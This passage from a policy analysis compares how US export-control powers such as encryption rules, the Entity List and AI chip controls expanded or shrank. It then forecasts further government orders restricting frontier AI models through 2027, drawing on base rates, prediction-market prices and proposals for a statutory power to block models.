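| What triggers the licence | The product | The buyer |
| Who loses sales | Computer and software companies generally | Suppliers of the listed party |
| Main way round | Foreign and free software | New names, subsidiaries, foreign suppliers |
| Response | Officials relaxed the rules | Officials added names, and from 2020 controlled some foreign-made goods |
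| Early pressure from Congress | To loosen | Little |
| Constitutional claim | Publishing source code is speech | Weak for most foreign companies |
| Ten years after first use | Narrower | Same legal grounds |

What triggers a licence requirement seems to matter most, because it determines who will object. An encryption rule affected every company that sold products containing encryption abroad, and those companies had the same complaint at the same time. A new entry on the list affects only one firm's suppliers, and few of them will pay for a lobbying campaign over one lost customer. Exporters who do complain can apply for a licence, which eases some of the pressure to change the rule.

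Officials also had better ways to respond to evasion of the list than to strong encryption. If a listed firm changed its name, BIS could add the new one. When Huawei bought from foreign factories, BIS could control the sales because the factories depended on American equipment. For encryption, officials had planned to use key recovery, but companies and their customers did not want it.

Inside the government, support for the encryption controls had weakened by the late 1990s, while the list kept gaining supporters. Officials concerned with Chinese telecoms, repression in Xinjiang and Russian weapons could all use it, particularly after BIS added the general national security ground in 2008. The committee's voting rules also helped the list grow by making removal hard, whereas the White House could relax the encryption controls by having Commerce rewrite the rule.

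A good objection is that the two powers may simply have belonged to different periods. The encryption controls shrank in the late 1990s, when Washington wanted to encourage internet commerce and had no rival as strong as China is now. The Entity List also hardly grew then, and most of its growth came after 2018. If the government had taken control of encryption in 2018 instead, it might have kept the controls longer.

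Two later product controls help separate these explanations. The 2015 draft control on intrusion software failed even though concern about Chinese hacking was already high, because thousands of defenders used the same tools. The AI chip controls came during the rivalry with China and grew quickly. They restricted a product, as the encryption rules had, but two American companies made most of the affected chips and buyers abroad had no equal substitute. The period clearly mattered, but so did the number of sellers and the supply of substitutes. Controls on products can grow when officials have few companies to deal with and can withhold a physical input.

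### How strong each factor is

The tables rank each factor mainly by how well it separates the powers that widened from those that did not, and partly by whether a forecaster could have seen it when the power was first used.

| Possible driver | Visible at first use? | Fits | Does not fit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Targets evade, and officials can reach the workaround | Partly | AI chips, later growth of the Entity List, encryption in reverse | Tariffs, which widened without it | Moderate |
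| 2. Congress already wants more | Often | South Africa sanctions, rented chips, encryption in reverse | Tariffs | Weak to moderate |
| 3. The executive can act alone | Yes | All seven that widened | All five that did not | Explains speed only |
| 4. Renewal is automatic | Yes | Balkans and Sudan emergencies | AI chips, which widened without it | Explains duration |
| 5. Courts defer | Partly | IEEPA sanctions | Takeover bans | Weak |
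| 6. Targets are foreign | Yes | All seven that widened | All five that did not | Not testable here |
| 7. Congress later codifies | No | Bank closure of 1933 | Encryption | None as a predictor |

| Possible brake | Visible at first use? | Fits | Does not fit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A broad domestic industry bears the cost | Yes | Encryption, intrusion software draft, AI Diffusion Rule | Tariffs | Moderate |
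| 2. The product is available abroad | Yes | Encryption | Ordinary goods under the Entity List | Weak to moderate |
| 3. A court finds that the statute does not reach | Partly | Tariffs | Technology bans | Strong effect, one clear case |
| 4. A rival state retaliates | No | Affiliates Rule | Duties on Canada | Mixed |
| 5. A constitutional right is engaged | Often | Source code, WeChat | Takeover bans | Removes part of a power |
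| 6. The power becomes a bargaining chip | No | Pause in Entity List additions | AI chips, which later widened | Slows use only |

Twelve cases are very few for testing thirteen factors. If a factor were present in six of the seven powers that widened and in two of the five that did not, the pattern would look strong, but shuffling the twelve results at random would produce one at least as strong about 15 per cent of the time. No factor in the tables shows a pattern that strong across all twelve cases. The cases are also related to one another, and some of the support for the industry brake comes from drafts and suspended rules outside the twelve.

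The highest-ranked driver also has a hindsight problem. The condition that officials must be able to reach the workaround comes from comparing chips with encryption, so neither case independently tests it. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing is slightly better evidence. Chinese developers had found a route that BIS had long said was outside its rules, and the agency reached it by controlling the shipment of the chips.

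The tariffs contradict the top entries in both tables. Evasion did not prompt their extension, Congress had not asked for them, and their cost fell on importers of all kinds. The simplest explanation is that the President wanted them. He had threatened Mexico with IEEPA tariffs in 2019, six years before he imposed any. Such public threats are easy to find when a power is first used, and they may have predicted the 2025 tariffs better than anything about the statute or its targets. They are less useful for powers that officials run with little presidential attention, such as the Entity List for most of its history.

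## Forecasting government intervention in frontier AI deployment

Public threats came years before the first IEEPA tariffs, and BIS head Kessler and Pentagon technology chief Michael have now made similar threats about AI models. Their remarks make a second order more likely, but estimating the probability requires a precise question, a base rate and some adjustment for what is unusual about AI.

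### Questions with clear answers

A forecasting question needs a date, a defined event and agreement on what evidence will settle it. "Will the government control AI releases?" can't be scored because people disagree about cases like GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited that model at officials' request but described its situation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026).

Days after the June order, users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, wrote a good example of a forecasting question. *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* resolves yes if a US government body takes new, binding action before 2027 to restrict an American company's model other than Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An order counts even if officials later withdraw it. Threats, proposed rules and chip controls do not count. Another Manifold question excludes delays that a company makes after an informal request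 it had no legal duty to follow.

*Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), a question from the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a research organisation, used different criteria. It covered controls on frontier models up to 31 July 2026 but excluded any that applied to a single entity, so the June order could not have resolved the question as yes, although it fell within that period.

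The following questions run from 6 December 2026 to 31 December 2027 and mostly use Manifold's approach:

- Does a US government body issue a binding order that newly restricts access to a named AI model from an American developer? A renewed order on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 counts.
- Does BIS put into effect a rule that requires a licence to give foreigners access to a whole class of AI models, or to export their weights?
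- Does a bill become law that lets a federal body block the deployment or training of an AI model?
- Does a federal court hold that giving customers online access to a model is not an export under the EAR?
- Does a developer or an established news outlet report that officials asked an American company to delay or limit a release?

None of these events exactly fits the coding rule's definition of widening. A letter to a second developer on the same ground would resolve the first question as yes, but the rule would count it only as wider use. A new statute would be a separate legal power with its own first use. A base rate for widening is therefore only a starting point for each question.

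### From a tally to a yearly rate

If *k* of *n* past cases widened, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next case will widen as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula assumes that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before any cases were observed. It pulls estimates from small samples towards one half, so one widening in one case gives 67 per cent instead of 100. Four out of five gives 71 per cent, and four out of eight gives 50.

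If the yearly rate is constant, a ten-year probability *P* converts to a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10), so 71 per cent over ten years is about 12 per cent a year.

| Past cases | Widened | Estimate over ten years | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table, cases with a result | 5 of 8 | 60% | 8.8% |
| Same, doubtful codings all for widening | 6 of 7 | 78% | 14.0% |
| Cases with a result plus comparison group | 7 of 12 | 57% | 8.1% |
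| Main table, open cases counted as a no | 5 of 12 | 43% | 5.4% |
| Main table, powers at least ten years old | 1 of 4 | 33% | 4.0% |
| Individual IEEPA emergencies | 10 of 51 | 21% | 2.3% |

The highest yearly rate in the table is six times the lowest, so the choice of reference class matters far more than the choice of formula. The first row fits the AI case best because the June order began a new kind of use rather than adding a measure under an existing one. But that row's rate is probably too high, because the tally includes recent powers only if they have already expanded.

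The rate was not constant either, since three of the five powers that widened did so within six months, and the other two took about one and a half and four years. The AI power has now gone 176 days without widening. Five of the eight cases with a result also went that long without widening, and two of those five widened later. From those five cases, the rule of succession gives a 43 per cent chance that the AI power will widen in the remaining nine and a half years, or just under 6 per cent a year. The 176 days without widening are therefore a good reason to lower the estimate from 60 per cent.

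### The request thirteen days later

At an annual rate of 8.8 per cent, a power has about a 0.3 per cent chance of widening in any given 13 days. Yet on 25 June, 13 days after the order against Anthropic, Axios reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Altman had told his staff about the request the day before, according to The Information.

Early bunching explains a little of this gap, as the chip letters became a general rule in only 42 days, but most of it comes from which events are counted. The request to OpenAI used no legal power, so the tally would have excluded it. Officials also pressured companies informally in the older cases. In the 1980s, for example, the Defense Department discouraged Japanese takeovers before the government had the power to block them. A count that included such pressure would show the older powers spreading faster too.

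The 13 days may also measure the wrong interval, since OpenAI had been working with officials before the shutdown. Officials' recent behaviour towards developers with very capable models is a better reference class for forecasting requests. In June 2026 they asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back. Two requests in one month suggest that another within a year is very likely, but they are much weaker evidence about whether officials will issue another order.

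### How frontier AI scores

| Driver or brake | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Effect on formal controls |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can reach workarounds | Yes for models on American servers, no for foreign open-weight models | Mixed |
| Congress wants more | Yes, but through a statute with standards | Wider |
| The executive can act alone | Yes, by private letter | Faster |
| Renewal is automatic | No order in force to renew | None |
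| Courts defer | Probably, though no court has ruled | Slightly wider |
| Targets are foreign | The developer was American, and American customers lost access | Narrower |
| A broad industry bears the cost | Many customers do, but developers disagree | Slightly narrower |
| The product is available abroad | Increasingly | Narrower |
| The statute may not reach | Plausible, especially over the skipped comment period | Narrower, but late |
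| A rival state retaliates | Little so far | Small |
| A constitutional right is engaged | Strongest for published source code | Exceptions for some models |
| The power becomes a bargaining chip | Lutnick lifted the order in return for promises | Fewer orders |

Like the chips under export controls, frontier AI has only a few sellers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a service open to anyone with an email address has none. Users can hide their location or pass a model's answers to someone else. But Anthropic's servers were enough of a chokepoint for the company to switch off both models within hours. Officials can control whether an American developer serves a model much more easily than who uses it.

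Models whose weights anyone can download look more like encryption. According to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to run on their own hardware the day after the June order. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. BIS seems to have chosen chips as its chokepoint, since its November rule restricted the hardware that Chinese companies rent and did not restrict models.

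Foreign competition weakens the case for controlling models that have close rivals, but it matters less for the few most capable models. Officials may put a high value on delaying a foreign military by six months even if an equivalent model is on its way, and they accepted a similar trade-off when they restricted chip exports.

Industry resistance is also weaker than it was over encryption. In the 1990s most computer companies wanted the controls loosened, whereas Anthropic has asked for a government power to block models and OpenAI has been more guarded. According to Hiru News, OpenAI said the access process for GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from defenders and partners.

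Free-speech claims could protect some developers while leaving the rest of the government's export-control power intact. A programmer who publishes weights and code can cite the encryption cases. A company selling access to a closed model would have to argue that the model's answers are speech and that requiring licenses for foreign customers restrains that speech. Even if the company won, officials could still control unpublished weights.

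The new Congress could encourage or restrain intervention. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chips reaching China, which would encourage tighter controls. The senators who wrote in August wanted predictable rules, and a hostile Congress may also object to private letters that favour or punish particular companies.

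Together, the scores do not justify moving the probability of widening by June 2036 far from 43 per cent. The main factors raising it are the speed of letters and the small number of developers, and the main factors lowering it are foreign models and the harm to Americans.

### Forecasts made in June 2026

In mid-June, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, gave Fable 5 a 57 per cent chance of returning before 1 July and a 67 per cent chance of returning before 10 July. CNBC's *Prediction market traders speculate Anthropic will restore access quickly to AI model* reported similar Kalshi prices and a 67 per cent chance of a return by 1 July on Polymarket, another market. On 16 June, Polymarket traders gave a 49 per cent chance that the government would withdraw its ban by 30 June, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on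 all foreign use* (2026), though only 93 people had traded that contract.

As the talks dragged on, the market price for access returning before 1 July fell, and by about 23 June it was 36 per cent, according to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* The same page gave a model's estimate of 17 per cent. Struct listed a market on a return by 1 July at 17 per cent, with $584,000 traded.

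Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. Contracts on withdrawal by 30 June and on access by 1 July should therefore have paid out, while those on access before 1 July should not have.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

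| Forecast | Made | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban withdrawn by 30 June | 16 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| Access by 1 July | Mid-June | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Access before 1 July | Mid-June | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Access before 10 July | Mid-June | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Access by 1 July | About 23 June | 17% | Yes | 0.69 |
| Access before 1 July | About 23 June | 36% | No | 0.13 |
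| Access before 10 July, market | About 23 June | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |
| Access before 10 July, Octagon AI's model | About 23 June | 29% | Yes | 0.51 |
| Anthropic sues by 31 July | Mid-June | 38% | No | 0.14 |

The last row comes from Manifold's *Will Anthropic legally challenge the US government directive to suspend access*. The other eight all depend on when Commerce lifted the controls, so the scores amount to little more than one test. The price for a return by 3 July rose 75 points in a day to 99 cents on the dollar, according to Orrery, so the decision surprised most traders. Officials and Anthropic had negotiated in private, and outsiders had little information. Longer-dated contracts did better. On 24 June, traders gave a 91 per cent chance of a return by the end of July, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*.

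Forecasts about the spread of controls are fewer and harder to score. In mid-June, Manifold traders put the chance of a binding order on another American model by the end of 2026 at 52 per cent. One trader estimated 70 per cent, reasoning that the government needed to act only once in 195 days and had just shown that it would. With less than four weeks left, no such order has appeared. Other Manifold traders gave a 20 per cent chance of something comparable happening to an OpenAI model by the end of the year. The request over GPT-5.6 came within days, although whether it was "comparable" depends on how much the absence of a legal order matters.

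FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a 40 per cent chance that Americans would regain access without Anthropic fully meeting the White House's demands. Access returned after a deal, but Anthropic had not built the near jailbreak-proof safeguards that the question described, so one could reasonably score the forecast either way.

Older questions ran into the same trouble with the AI Diffusion Rule. In late 2024, 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75 per cent chance of such controls before 2026. Manifold's copy, *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, still stood at 80 per cent in July 2025, two months after BIS had dropped enforcement of the rule. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* argued that the rule's control on model weights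 should resolve that question as yes. The coding rule counts that control as widening on paper only.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether the United States would impose broad new export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights between May and December 2025 (*Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*). The final crowd forecast was 5 per cent, and no qualifying control appeared. Nobody seems to have published an expert survey on government orders against AI models.

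### Was the order a precedent?

Some commentators predicted in June that the government would use the new tool again. The R Street Institute called it a standing policy tool "bound to be used again", whoever held the White House. Commerce has not sent a second letter, which would confirm the prediction. The prediction remains open and, because it has no deadline, cannot be disproved.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argued that decisions about single companies can build up until they work like an unwritten rule. How many models the rule covers depends on which test officials use. Under an incremental-risk test, they would control a model only if it gave adversaries something they could not get elsewhere, so controls would be rare. Under a capability test, they would control any model with a dangerous ability, which could cover nearly every frontier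 model. Hoefer expected agencies to drift towards the capability test because it is easier to apply.

The request to OpenAI fits that expectation, because a source said officials acted because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities at a time when Mythos itself was already available to some users. If officials keep intervening on the basis of capability, the number of interventions will grow with the number of strong models, even if the law stays the same.

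On 15 June, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* gave two reasons to doubt that the order itself would last: its improvised legal basis, and the unfinished testing process in the executive order signed ten days before it. Both reasons depended on Anthropic suing. The order did end within weeks, but through negotiation rather than a lawsuit.

No developer has needed a licence since 30 June, but by July some observers thought a licensing system already existed. Fortune (2026) described one that officials improvised while denying they ran it, and CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wrote that the order had turned voluntary review into required oversight. Both described the pressure on companies well but overstated its legal force. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) stressed the government's reversals,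 which seem to reflect more accurately how officials behaved.

### Proposals for a power to block models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government power to block dangerous AI models. Axios reported the essay on 10 June (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), two days before the government effectively used such a power against the company. Amodei's proposed power would apply when an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order partly shared the proposal's purpose but had none of these safeguards.

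In September Amodei argued for slowing AI development, starting with outside evaluators with employee-like access inside companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that companies that signed the White House accord that month accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

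*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training as well as deployment, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states get ahead.

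People outside Anthropic received the plan coolly, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Patriot Post similarly asked who stood to benefit most from the rules in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026).

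Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry here. Audits and resident evaluators cost a large company proportionally less than a small one, and a limit on the speed of AI development could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it starts. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not oppose regulation and expects an unregulated race to have the worst outcomes, but thinks the industry should not be trusted to police itself.

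In Anthropic's defence, its proposed rules would also bind the company, which already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit. The present arrangement also risks favouritism, since companies negotiate privately with officials who have published no criteria. A law with thresholds based on a model's tested abilities, set by people with no stake in any developer, would be harder to capture than one that required credentials only the largest companies could afford.

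The charge makes a statute less likely in the short term because it gives the White House a reason to veto one. Even with a President willing to sign, Congress took over a year after the Dubai Ports dispute to pass the CFIUS law of 2007.

### Objections to the analogy

Past controls may be a poor guide because most covered goods, payments or ownership, while Fable 5 is a service. A machine sold abroad stays the same for years, but developers replace their models within months, so an order naming two models soon has little left to restrict. Officials who want lasting control are therefore more likely to issue repeated orders or a broader rule. They faced the same problem with Nvidia, and their first letter to the company already covered future chips of similar power.

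A stronger objection is that developers can copy a strong model's abilities through distillation, and nobody can recall published weights. If controls cannot keep an ability from spreading, officials may drop them, as they dropped controls on most encryption. A government could still want some control over the best model in the months before others catch up.

The June order may also have resulted from a quarrel between one administration and one company. Forecast International noted the "bad blood" between them and suggested reading less into the order if that was the main cause. On this view, the risk falls once the people involved leave or make peace. The request to OpenAI counts against this theory, and so does the technology emergency behind the TikTok and WeChat bans. That emergency outlasted both the bans and the President who declared it, so a tool created in a personal quarrel could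 also remain useful to later officials.

### Estimates to the end of 2027

Manifold's 52 per cent probability of a second order within 199 days implies a chance of about 74 per cent a year, while the historical record implies about 9 per cent. By 5 December the government had gone 176 days without a second order. The chance of a gap that long was about 52 per cent at the market's rate and 96 per cent at the historical rate. A forecaster who gave the two rates equal weight in June should now favour the historical rate by nearly two to one. Weighting the two rates by those odds gives a 33 per cent chance of a second order by the end of 2027.

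Officials can often get what they want by asking, which is a reason to lower the figure slightly. Kessler's and Michael's threats are a reason to raise it, but a request backed by a threat may make the order unnecessary.

| Event by 31 December 2027 | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another binding order on a named model | 30% | The blend above, slightly reduced |
| General rule on model access or weights | 10% | BIS deleted its weights category in November, though Kessler expects more rules |
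| Statute allowing a federal body to block models | 10% | Interest in the new Congress, but a likely veto |
| Court ruling that online access is not an export | 2% | Needs an order, a lawsuit and a decision |
| Another reported request to limit a release | 85% | Two in June 2026 alone |

The estimate for a court ruling against the government is the product of three guesses: a 30 per cent chance of an order, a 40 per cent chance that somebody then sues, and a 15 per cent chance that a judge reaches the question and rules against the government in time. Companies have more reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, than to sue. The other figures are also judgements, and none is accurate to within a few points.

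### What to watch

A developer's open refusal of a request would be the best test of officials' threats. If Commerce responded with a letter, the first question would be settled. If nothing happened for two or three months, the estimated probability of a second order should fall by about half, and other developers would feel freer to refuse.

| Development | Likely timing | Effect on the estimates |
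|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts the public process for identifying AI models as an emerging technology | Any time | General rule rises above 50% |
| BIS drops its view that remote access is not an export | After comments on the chip rule close, 19 January 2027 | General rule rises, court ruling falls |
| Congress takes up the Remote Access Security Act again | From January 2027 | General rule rises, since the Act would supply a clearer legal basis |
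| The Super Intelligence Force publishes test thresholds | By mid-February 2027 | Surprise orders become less likely, a rule more likely |
| The White House backs a law to block models, or leading Republicans sponsor one | 2027 | Statute rises to 30% or more |
| A serious attack is traced to a released model | Any time | Orders, rules and statute all rise sharply |
| A Chinese open-weight model matches the best American ones | Possibly 2027 | Orders on American models fall, tighter chip controls become more likely |
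| The Commerce Secretary adds countries to the chip rule | Any time | Little change for models |

The last item could mislead people who count every new restriction as evidence about controls on AI models. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The chip controls can therefore expand to more countries without a new rule or any change to the controls on models.
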